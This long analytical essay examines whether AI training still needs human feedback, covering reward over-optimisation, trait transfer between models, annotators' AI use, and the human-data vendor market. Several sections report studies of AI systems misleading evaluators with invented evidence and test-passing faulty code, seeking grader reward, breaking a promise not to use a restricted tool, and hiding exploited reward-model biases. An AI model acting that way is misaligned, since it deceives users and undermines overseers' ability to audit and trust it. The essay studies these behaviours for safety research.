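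Zhang and colleagues also tested two image generators, one whose users preferred warm colours and one whose users preferred cool ones. Both trained on half real images and half selected synthetic ones, some of which came from the other model. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images per round for the warm model, which raised the selected share from 50% to 60%. Its output then matched its users' taste better when at most 30% of its synthetic images came from the other model, but worse in a setting where more of them did.

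The extra images came partly from a model trained to satisfy people with the opposite taste. Counting them all as human-selected hid this conflict, but human judgment itself was not at fault. In most published language-model pipelines, one model learns from another but not the reverse, which is a weaker form of coupling. But as Chinese and American developers train on each other's open models, it may become harder to tell from a count of human labels whose preferences those labels contain.

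### Optimising a flawed judge

Loss of variety can happen even with an accurate judge, whereas over-optimisation happens when training exploits the judge's errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a milder problem related to over-optimisation, in which a model retrains on those of its outputs that a verifier accepts. In a linear model with enough data, each round shrinks the distance between the model and the verifier's beliefs by at least a constant factor.

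Suppose the truth is 0, the verifier believes 1, and the model starts at −2. If the distance to the verifier shrinks by a fifth each round, the model's position after k rounds is

1 − 3 × 0.8^k.

It is almost exactly right after five rounds, at 0.02, but overshoots to 0.68 after ten and reaches 0.97 after 20. A developer who checked only against the verifier would see steady progress throughout.

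Yi and colleagues also started with an image model trained on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated best. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the model reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 real digits. But the verifier had also been trained on those 60,000 digits. With verifiers trained on less real data, the images stopped improving sooner or even got worse.

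The best-known measurement for language models comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for people, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised a chat model against the small ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n responses, the true gain followed

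gain = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far selection has moved the output from its starting point (it is the square root of a statistical distance, ln n − (n − 1)/n). The constant α reflects the early benefit and β the judge's flaws. With invented values of 1 and 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which means choosing from about 150 responses. Choosing from about 22,000 brings it back down to 0.75.

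Larger reward models and more labels improved the result, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. The large reward model was a substitute for people, so the curve's shape is more reliable than its numbers. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same problem with newer judges in their work on rubrics. Old human text can't correct these errors, because they concern outputs that didn't exist when people wrote it. The remedy is new human labels on the model's current outputs.

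### Traits passed between related models

AI judges sometimes prefer their own writing, and *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that they can also prefer the writing of models trained on their output. The researchers trained copies of a small Mistral model on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had the same two models judge these students. On average, each judge gave its own student a win rate about 24% above the mean of the two judges' ratings of that student. For example, one judge might give its student 62% and the other judge give it 38%. The effect was close to zero when GPT-4o was paired with Llama 3.3. It was also much smaller when students learned from preference pairs instead of imitating answers. Using a judge unrelated to the model that wrote the training data is therefore a sensible precaution, though unrelated judges share many errors too.

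Models can also pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on the sequences. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A model fine-tuned on numbers from a model that earlier training had made malicious gave harmful answers in nearly 10% of cases.

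The mathematics is short if the changes are small. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters and the teacher then moves by a step Δ. Its outputs on any prompts change by approximately JΔ, where J is the matrix of how outputs respond to parameters. A student that imitates those outputs takes a step proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two steps is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The argument fails if the two start from different parameters, and in the experiments the effect mostly disappeared between different base models.

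*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced the transfer to a small number of tokens on which teachers with different traits would have made different choices. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the transfer, and even paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough. Accidental transfer therefore seems less likely than the owl result suggests. But pipelines that merge specialists derived from the same base model still meet the main condition for it, and reading the training data would not reveal the problem.

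### Human labels made with AI

Including a minimum share of human data works only if people actually produced that data. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated from keystrokes and a trained detector that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts. In a follow-up on another platform, the estimate was about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), 34% of participants on the survey platform Prolific said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

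These figures come from writing tasks, where AI saves the most effort. Picking the better of two responses is quicker, so annotators have less reason to use a chatbot, but their use of one is harder to detect. If a third of a 10% human share is really AI output, the guaranteed floor falls from 10% of human frequencies to 6.7%.

AI assistance can improve labels. Liu and colleagues' annotators were far more useful when they had search engines and AI assistants. But a label can become more accurate while becoming less independent, which matters most in a calibration set. Suppose an AI judge overstates a new model's win rate by 8 points, and a third of the annotators copy the verdicts of that judge or a very similar one. The measured bias falls to 5.3 points. A developer who subtracts this from a 58% win rate then reports 52.7% instead of 50%, and collecting more labels in the same way makes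 the wrong figure look more certain.

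## Safety arguments for and against keeping human feedback

Even where AI labels produce equally good chat models, developers may have safety reasons to keep people involved. But those who argue about this often have different jobs in mind:

- supplying the training signal, where people judge responses and the model learns from their judgments
- auditing the model, where people judge it in tests whose results stay out of training
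- writing the standard, where people decide what counts as a good response

A good argument for keeping people in one of these jobs can be a poor argument for keeping them in another.

### Why people might still be needed

AI judges share many errors, and people make somewhat different ones, so people should catch mistakes that a whole panel of judges misses. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend make a similar argument for users' complaints, which revealed faults that a judge could not find by reading the text. A panel can miss many mistakes, since all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same items far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

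However, people's errors aren't fully independent of the AI judges' errors. Like the judges, people favor long answers and confident prose, and some now use AI to produce their labels. The value of human feedback therefore depends on how often people catch the errors that judges miss. Suppose a panel of judges approves 50 wrong answers. If people catch 60% of them, 20 get through. If people share more of the judges' errors and catch only 20%, 40 get through. A few experts can measure this rate on a sample, so the argument for human feedback is strongest for auditing. It supports using human labels for training mainly where developers already know that the judges fail.

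Another argument for keeping human feedback is that the people who live with a model's behaviour have a claim to a say in how much risk a company accepts in exchange for helpfulness. Experiments can't settle that choice. These people should therefore keep deciding as they see the results, instead of approving a document once. The companies already treat their documents as provisional. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI means its specification of model behaviour to apply up to three months ahead, and that Anthropic expects Claude's constitution to change in important ways. It also argues that the behaviour companies choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones, so a provisional choice may last.

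But people can revise a document without labelling anything. Annotators also have little authority over a model's values, because they follow the company's instructions and nobody chose them to represent users. The argument therefore gives little reason to include human ratings in the reward. It does support keeping human authors and, to some extent, human auditors, since authors often discover a gap in their rules only when somebody shows them a case.

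Norms and uses also change, while a trained judge or a written rule stays the same until someone updates it. On this view, developers need a steady supply of fresh human judgments. Spangher and colleagues make a version of this argument about norms that a group shares but changes too often to write down. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) takes the idea of learning from users further by modeling copies of an AI agent that multiply or disappear depending on whether users reward their actions. Its mathematics assumes that people's rewards follow a fixed pattern that the agents don't influence, so it doesn't cover changing norms.

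Detecting a change in people's preferences takes far fewer labels than training a model. Suppose 60% of people preferred a detailed answer to a cautious one last year, and 50% do now. If 400 people judge the same pair each time, the difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a 10-point change would stand out. Each round would cost $400 to $4,000 or more at Lambert's prices. Using the same responses both times shows that the people have changed and not the model. Finding new uses, however, requires new prompts. This argument, too, mostly supports auditing.

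The last argument for keeping human feedback is accountability. If a model harms someone, somebody must be able to explain why it followed the standard it did and have the power to change that standard. An AI judge can do neither, so people must remain responsible. This supports having named people write the rules, but it counts against relying on anonymous ratings. People can trace a bad rule to its author and date, but they can't tell which of 100,000 comparisons led a model to flatter users.

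### Learning to convince instead of to be right

The main objection to human feedback is that people reward answers that agree with them or sound right. A model trained on their approval may learn to flatter them, as GPT-4o did after an OpenAI update, or to make its mistakes more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to make wrong answers more convincing when nobody intends it.

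Researchers trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and generated an argument for each answer. The other wrote Python programs. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers to judge the first model's answers in three minutes each, and ten students who knew Python to judge the programs in ten minutes each. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether a model had produced an output before or after reinforcement learning.

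The reading model was trained with one of two reward models. One had learned from careful, untimed human judgments of arguments, and the other from Arena votes. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

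| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: careful judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading: Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the models were hardly more accurate. With the first reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. The students evaluating the trained model's programs spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators were not simply less careful.

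After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and defended its wrong answers consistently, whereas before training it had sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the tests students thought to write. One such program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easier to see.

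The models Wen and colleagues tested are old, and evaluators had three minutes to read a passage that would take most people about fifteen, so the result applies mainly to hurried evaluators. It also doesn't show that the feedback caused harm because it came from humans. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true answers instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. The programming reward used no human labels, so training on a weak automatic check can also produce a model that fools people. Replacing annotators with an AI judge that rewards the same confident prose would not fix the problem.

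The experiment is still a strong argument against using hurried approval as the main training signal. More careful labels did not fix the problem, since the reward model trained on untimed judgments did at least as much damage as the one trained on Arena votes. But the experiment gives no reason to stop having people write the standard.

### People with AI assistants

Evaluators who lack the knowledge to tell which answer is right will mostly judge presentation, however patient they are, so the developer may do better with an automatic check. HealthBench gives this argument some support, because physicians could no longer improve on the answers of OpenAI's April 2025 models.

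A middle position is to keep people in charge but give them AI help. This help can come from a critic, which is a model that points out faults in an answer, or from a debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Other assistants break a task into smaller parts or write tests for a program. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Khan and colleagues that debating with more persuasive models leads to more truthful answers, but add that most research on AI assistance had not tested the assistance on subtle, misleading errors.

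Debate could help against some of the tricks in the experiment. For example, the trained model used invented economic statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and an opponent could have pointed out that those statistics weren't in the passage. The person would still have to judge the objection, which is harder when the fault is a plausible but mistaken causal claim.

More recent results are mixed. Liu and colleagues found that annotators were far more useful when they had AI assistants, search engines and written guidance, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the AI. In *EduPanel*, experts missed more than half of the errors planted in an AI system's assessments. A good assistant can therefore improve people's judgment, but people also tend to accept an assessment that looks finished.

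The value of a critic depends on which errors it finds. Suppose a person would approve 65 of 100 wrong answers, close to the rate in the reading task, but always accepts a valid criticism. If one critic finds the fault in 45 of the 100, spread evenly, about 36 wrong answers still get approved. Another critic also finds 45 faults, but 32 of them are in answers the person would have rejected anyway. It catches only 13 of the 65 the person would have approved, so 52 still get approved. The second critic is much less useful, even though both have the same detection rate. A critic related to the model that wrote the answers may be more likely to resemble the second, because the two models miss the same kinds of errors.

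AI assistance is a reasonable way to help people judge difficult work, but it doesn't restore fully independent human judgment. A developer who uses the same AI critic in training and auditing could carry its errors into both. It would be safer to audit with a critic from another model family and to measure how it affects people's ability to catch convincing mistakes.

### A written standard instead of ratings

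Anyone can read a constitution, and a judge can apply the same text to every response, whereas thousands of ratings mix many people's unstated standards. Developers might therefore get more consistent and accountable behaviour by writing principles and letting models apply them. Anthropic took this approach with Constitutional AI, as did Mu and colleagues at OpenAI with a set of rules that were also easier to correct than faulty human labels.

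But *Lecture 13* of Lambert's course stresses that a constitution is an input to training and does not describe the model's final behaviour, so people can't learn how the model behaves just by inspecting the document. Anthropic drew principles for its May 2023 constitution from its own research, the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. A reader can question the use of Apple's terms as a source of values, but can't tell from the text alone how the judge interpreted each principle or which one prevailed when two conflicted.

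When Anthropic began training Claude's character as a separate step, its researchers also closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour, rather than relying on the text alone. A constitution therefore removes much of the need for human feedback as a training signal, but people still write the standard and audit the result. It works less well for taste, because written criteria miss part of what readers like.

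### Models that learn to please the grader

These arguments assume that it matters who does the grading. It might matter less if reinforcement learning teaches a model to work out what any grader rewards and produce it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). It is hard to detect because a model that tries to serve its users and a model that tries to score well with its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want.

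The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, created a conflict by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, automatic graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents have the preferences the other way round. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops.

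If one copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. If the model followed users' preferences instead, the gap would be negative.

They applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training continued. When the documents left out the grader and put users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation in conflict with one another, the gaps stayed small and changed comparatively little. The model had become more sensitive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

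The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test of honesty in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish a coding task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they had described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The individual rates are less reliable than the difference between them, because the documents probably made honesty more prominent in both cases.

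*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, did not find the effect when it repeated the test on Olmo 3, whose developers had published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards. Højmark and colleagues' study also compares an automatic grader with users and developers but not with a human grader, so it can't show that human and automatic grading have the same effect on a model.

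Work on how behaviours spread during training suggests a partial answer. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour's gain in each batch of training is

gain = c × π × A,

where π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, A is the average advantage of those responses under the reward, and c is a constant for the training recipe. The gain is in log-weight, so a positive one makes the behaviour more likely. Suppose flattery appears in 10% of responses and has an average advantage of 0.4 with human graders but only 0.1 with an AI judge. The gain is 0.04c with the first and 0.01c with the second, so flattery initially spreads four times as fast with the human graders. In this case the grader's identity matters a great deal.

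It may matter much less for reward-seeking, because guessing what the grader wants can help with any grader. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If this is right, adding human graders to a mixture of AI judges and verifiers might not prevent reward-seeking, and the extra variety might even encourage it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Comparing those pressures under human and automatic graders would test the idea more directly.

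Even a perfect grader could reinforce traits it doesn't reward. In a simulation from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), only the quality of an action earned a reward, but a trait that tended to accompany quality also became more common. Similarly, people who rate answers for accuracy could spread a tone that happens to go with accurate answers.

Reinforcement learning can also have good side effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations. OpenAI reports improvements on dozens of alignment benchmarks, which extended beyond the training domains and lasted under adversarial pressure. This is evidence that the choice of what to reward still matters. The results don't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that optimizes for a grader's approval may also score well on alignment tests, as Højmark and colleagues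 point out. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of such tests.

### Auditors who stay out of training

An audit gives different information if nobody trains on it. The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains this with two people looking for a French speaker. One asks passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first person who can do so speaks French. The other puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 for saying a particular sentence in French. A passer-by who speaks no French gets a chatbot to translate it, so saying the sentence no longer shows that someone speaks French.

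The benefit can be calculated. Let b be the share of candidate models that are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend, and let r be how many times likelier an aligned model is to pass the audit than a misaligned one. Among the models that pass,

aligned share = b × r / (b × r + 1 − b).

If half the candidates are aligned and r is 10, an audit raises the aligned share to 91%. If training on the audit teaches every model to pass, r falls to 1 and the share stays at 50%. The post also acknowledges the objection that a weak audit helps little when aligned models are rare. If 1% of candidates are aligned and r is 2, the audit raises the share only to about 2%.

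A developer that kept every good test out of training would lose the improvements that some of them could bring to the model. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some measures belong in training and others in reserve, and that what a developer leaves out determines how well it can measure alignment later. For human feedback, this favours using some judgments to help train a judge and having different people audit the outcome with different methods.

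Having different people evaluate a model than helped train it is not enough by itself. The evaluators who were misled in Wen and colleagues' experiment had no part in training the models, but the training rewards imitated the weaknesses of people like them, and the models learned to exploit those weaknesses. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had caught a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the models that had learned to mislead people as an unintended result of training.

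A good audit result also means little unless the developer knows how many faults the auditors miss. *calibrating alignment evals* compares a 97% pass rate from a test that detects 60% of faults with the same rate from one that detects 99%. If neither test raises false alarms, the true fault rates are 5% and about 3%. Auditors who approved 65% of wrong answers, as in the reading task, would detect only 35% of faults, so a 97% pass rate would mean a fault rate of nearly 9%.

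Developers can estimate the detection rate by giving auditors models with known faults. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of one such model, which was trained to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it does so. Four teams of people had investigated the original in an exercise, and their methods later informed audits of production models. This kind of audit requires more of people than choosing the better of two answers, but they also have time and evidence that the graders in training didn't have.

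## Demand for human data: bottleneck or luxury

AI companies' spending is also some evidence of how much they still need people. A company that pays vendors hundreds of millions of dollars for human data presumably expects something that models can't supply more cheaply. But "human data" covers much more than preference comparisons, and the amount spent doesn't show how much worse the company's models would be without the data.

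### Sellers and buyers

Much of this money goes to vendors, which recruit contractors and check their work. Mercor, a three-year-old vendor, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to company financial documents reported by The Information in July. That was 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers.

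Gross revenue counts everything customers pay, and Mercor passes about two thirds of it on to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. Mercor's June sales, multiplied by twelve, came to $2 billion. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimates that this annualised figure reached $3 billion by the end of October.

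Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has grown even faster from a smaller base. The Information reported that Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training was nearly $1 billion by April 2026, up from $550 million in January and at most $10 million a year earlier.

Forecasts in this business warrant some caution. Scale AI, an older vendor, told Fortune (2024) that it expected $1.4 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2024. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, quote a Bloomberg report that put Scale's actual 2024 revenue at about $870 million. The forecast was for a year-end rate and the reported figure is a total for the year, but the gap is still large. Surge AI, which long avoided outside investors, took in more than $1 billion in 2024, according to Reuters. Snorkel AI grew out of Stanford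 research on replacing hand labelling with programs, but it too now sells data made by experts.

These totals reflect the decisions of a few buyers. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta as a customer after a security breach. Many purchases are trials. Individual researchers at some AI companies sign their own contracts with data start-ups, and Anthropic has tried many vendors, according to The Information. However, vendors' revenue leaves out the growing amount of data that AI companies produce with their own staff.

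### From ratings to tasks

In *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups*, written when Mercor's annualised revenue was $100 million, Palazzolo described the company's contractors as experts who rated a model's answers or taught it a better approach. Vendors now also sell environments, simulated workplaces where a model can practise. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI developers about this trade for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. In one typical environment, the model works in a copy of Excel. Its task might be to create a table of revenue by region, which a grader, usually automatic, compares with a reference solution.

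Mercor, Surge and Handshake used to sell mainly human labels and now sell environments too. According to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

The prices come from Lambert, from Barber and Denain, and from a newsletter by The Information on small businesses that test models.

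| What the buyer gets | Reported price |
|---|---|
| An ordinary comparison of two responses | $1 to $10 or more |
| A training task with a grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A business owner's task and ranking of models | $1,000 (the owner's pay) |
| A copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A small contract for preference data | About $500,000 |

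Ordinary comparisons can't explain most of Mercor's growth. At $10 each, $614 million would buy 61 million of them in six months, whereas Meta collected little more than a million for Llama 2. Comparisons by doctors or lawyers cost more, so they could account for a larger share of the revenue, but no vendor publishes a breakdown.

Robot makers buy human data that has nothing to do with judging language models. Maxinsights pays people to wear cameras while they cook, clean and fold clothes, and sells the recordings to these companies. Its annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $250 million in a year, according to 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights*.

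Building a task still requires human judgment. Someone decides what counts as finished work and checks that the model can't get the reward by cheating. The task also has to be hard but possible, and several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, a second person may have to solve the task without seeing the answer, to show that it can be done. Developers may discard a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. They therefore need new tasks as models improve, much as they need new comparisons when a model changes.

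### The people who do the work

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star. That averages about $133 each. The story describes the contractors as helping to make their own jobs obsolete. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that top rates for this work reach $150 an hour or more, so the average contractor either earns much less than that or works less than an hour a day. Bianet calls even the best-paid workers expendable. The workers include professionals who have lost their jobs, writers without enough work, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do this on the side.

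The vendor micro1 pays Robby Hogle, who runs a heating and air-conditioning company in Michigan, $1,000 for each task, according to *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data* (2026). Hogle picks a tedious job such as payroll or processing invoices, has several anonymous models do it, and ranks them on speed, efficiency and accuracy. He hopes to complete 150 to 200 tasks in a quarter. The tasks add only three or four hours a week to office work he would be doing anyway, and he expects the income to last nine months at most.

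Hogle's rankings are preference data, so the expensive end of the market still includes comparisons. But one of Hogle's tasks costs micro1 roughly 100 times as much as even a $10 comparison. The extra money pays for access to a real company's work and for someone who can tell when an invoice is wrong.

### The case for a bottleneck

On the bottleneck view, models improve only where an expert can define good work, so the supply of experts limits progress. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. The United States alone has more than 800 occupations, each with tasks on which nobody has yet tested a model. Doing them well requires knowing how people generally do the job and how a particular company wants it done, and Foody says neither kind of knowledge is inherent in any model.

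Foody sells that knowledge, and makes the argument in a post announcing that Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. The argument has some support from customers of AI products, however. The newsletter about Hogle reports that many businesses still find models poor at simple tasks such as ordering inventory, even as they improve rapidly at mathematics and physics.

Barber and Denain also call creating environments and tasks a key bottleneck, but they describe mainly a management problem. One founder told them that finding experts "isn't that hard", but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher worried about how to stop contractors from simply using language models. If quality control is what limits supply, better AI checking could ease the bottleneck without more experts.

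Zhu and Kang, who don't argue as vendors, make the boldest claim about cost. They estimate that the main labelling companies' 2024 revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs of leading models, and conclude that human data will become the bottleneck if such trends continue. But this compares nearly all the vendors' sales with only the last step of training. The comparison looks very different in Barber and Denain, who count all the computing used for research and development. They cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on this computing in 2026, and a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments.

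Zhu and Kang also say that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024. This can't describe the whole market. Even if the 2024 total were $2 billion, all the vendors together would have earned only about $23 million in 2023, but Scale's forecast to Fortune implies that Scale alone was already earning hundreds of millions a year. The figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which would give great weight to Mercor's rise from almost nothing.

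Zhu and Kang's examples of individual models depend on an assumed price per sample. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 140,000 training samples and $500,000 of computing. At $100 a sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. But Zhu and Kang say this applies only if people had labelled the samples, and the developers could have obtained many of the answers from another model. The estimate therefore doesn't show that training the model required human labels.

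### The case for a luxury

Many teams manage without buying human comparisons. Lambert writes that new teams often use AI feedback or an existing reward model instead, and that few organisations have the staff and expertise to make full use of human data. Even experienced buyers waste a lot of the data they buy. A small contract might run for six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early data than the later data because of poor quality. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased data probably never reaches a final model.

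At least one large buyer, OpenAI, expected its spending on training data to fall from a forecast $500 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. That spending may include licensed text as well as contractors' work, and the vendors' sales show little sign of similar cuts across the industry.

A small improvement from human data can justify its price for a leading company but not for others. Suppose a company spends $19 billion on computing. If $1 billion of human data makes that computing 5.3% more productive, the data pays for itself. A start-up that spends $2 million on computing would need a 25% improvement to justify a $500,000 contract. Human data can therefore be a luxury for most teams even while total spending on it rises.

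High prices for individual tasks don't prove that expertise is scarce, because developers may pay more for reliable tasks to avoid wasting computing. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the start-up Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning. Suppose half of one vendor's $500 tasks are sound and the faults emerge only after training. Each sound task then costs (500 + 2,400)/0.5, or $5,800. If 90% of another vendor's $2,000 tasks are sound, each sound task costs (2,000 + 2,400)/0.9, or about $4,900, which makes the more expensive tasks the better purchase.

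The best evidence would be an ablation test by a developer that buys human data, in which it retrains a model without one part of the training data and measures the difference. None of the leading companies has published such a test for its paid human comparisons. NVIDIA's experiment with tasks from Surge did not include a version with model-written tasks. In published comparisons of human and AI labels, the results vary by type of work.

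Because the leading companies treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, open research can't test whether it is one. Their secrecy alone is weak evidence that the data is valuable. Barber and Denain report that AI companies produce data in-house partly to hide their training priorities, and they would have that reason even if the labels had little value. Exclusive rights to an environment or task cost four to five times as much as shared ones, but a seller who gives up four other customers would need about that much to break even. The premium does show that some buyers will pay to keep data from their rivals, whether or not they have measured what the data adds.

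### Learning from consequences

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect models to outgrow most human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a person who rates an answer usually does so before anyone has acted on it, so the model can't discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. For example, a model trained on ratings from people who only read cake recipes learns which ones sound delicious. To learn which ones taste good, it needs someone to bake the cakes and report back. Silver and Sutton want AI agents to learn from real results like these over long periods, using measurements such as a user's resting heart rate or exam marks.

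Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Their case is strong where a proof checker can confirm every result. Everyday work rarely has such a check, so vendors can sell training environments that provide one.

Environments are a step towards what Silver and Sutton propose, because the model acts and observes the results. 茄子 reports that some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback in certain settings. But people still design most of the simulated consequences, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named cheating on the grader as their main concern. Real consequences are harder to fake, but they may take months to appear and may not capture everything that matters. A fitness assistant might lower a user's heart rate by nagging,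 and the measurement wouldn't show how much the user hated it.

Silver and Sutton allow for this by having users' feedback adjust which measurements the agent tries to improve. Their argument is much stronger against having people rate individual answers than against using human judgment in general, since people would still choose the goals.

### Signals from users

Users also supply judgments for free. Lambert describes chatbots that ask users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or show two answers and record which one the user picks. According to SemiAnalysis, selected user data lets the programming-tool companies Cursor and Windsurf train competitive models without a large lab's resources. A programmer who asks for help with a real bug also supplies a realistic task.

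Signals from a product's users work best when users can soon tell whether an answer was useful. They are less helpful when users can't recognise a mistake, and the thumbs-up ratings behind the GPT-4o update seem to have encouraged flattery. User signals also cover only the work people already bring to the product. A company that wants its model to do payroll may have few useful records if businesses don't yet trust it with payroll.

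ChatGPT had nearly a billion weekly users in the summer of 2026, yet OpenAI was still one of Mercor's top customers. This is good evidence that free signals from users don't replace everything OpenAI buys. It is weaker evidence about preference comparisons, because OpenAI might get most of those from users and go to Mercor for tasks and expert grading.

### Evidence that would separate the views

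A developer could train four versions of the same model on equal budgets, spending one budget on paid human comparisons, one on AI labels, one on signals from users, and one on extra computing. People who had supplied none of the training data would then compare the versions' outputs without knowing which version produced each. Repeating this at several budgets would show whether the benefit of human data keeps growing, as the bottleneck view predicts, or soon levels off. Another trial, comparing expert-written with model-written tasks, would measure the value of environments separately from that of preferences.

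Such a test is affordable. Suppose paid comparisons raise a model's win rate against the version with AI labels from 50% to 52%. Distinguishing this from a tie takes about 2,500 judgments, which would cost $2,500 to $25,000 or more at Lambert's prices. Even at $86 each, the cost of GDPval's expert assessments, the total would be about $215,000, less than half the price of a small preference-data contract. The leading companies may well have run such tests privately.

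Vendors could also provide better evidence by reporting comparisons, expert tasks and environments separately. Chinese demand will be especially informative, because developers such as DeepSeek say they need few human labels. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients. Investors have already valued a Chinese rival of Surge at $1 billion, though it had only $30 million in orders, according to The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. If Chinese developers buy large numbers of human comparisons despite having cheap AI labels, the luxury view will be harder to defend. Large purchases of environments alone would not show whether human preference data is a bottleneck or a luxury.
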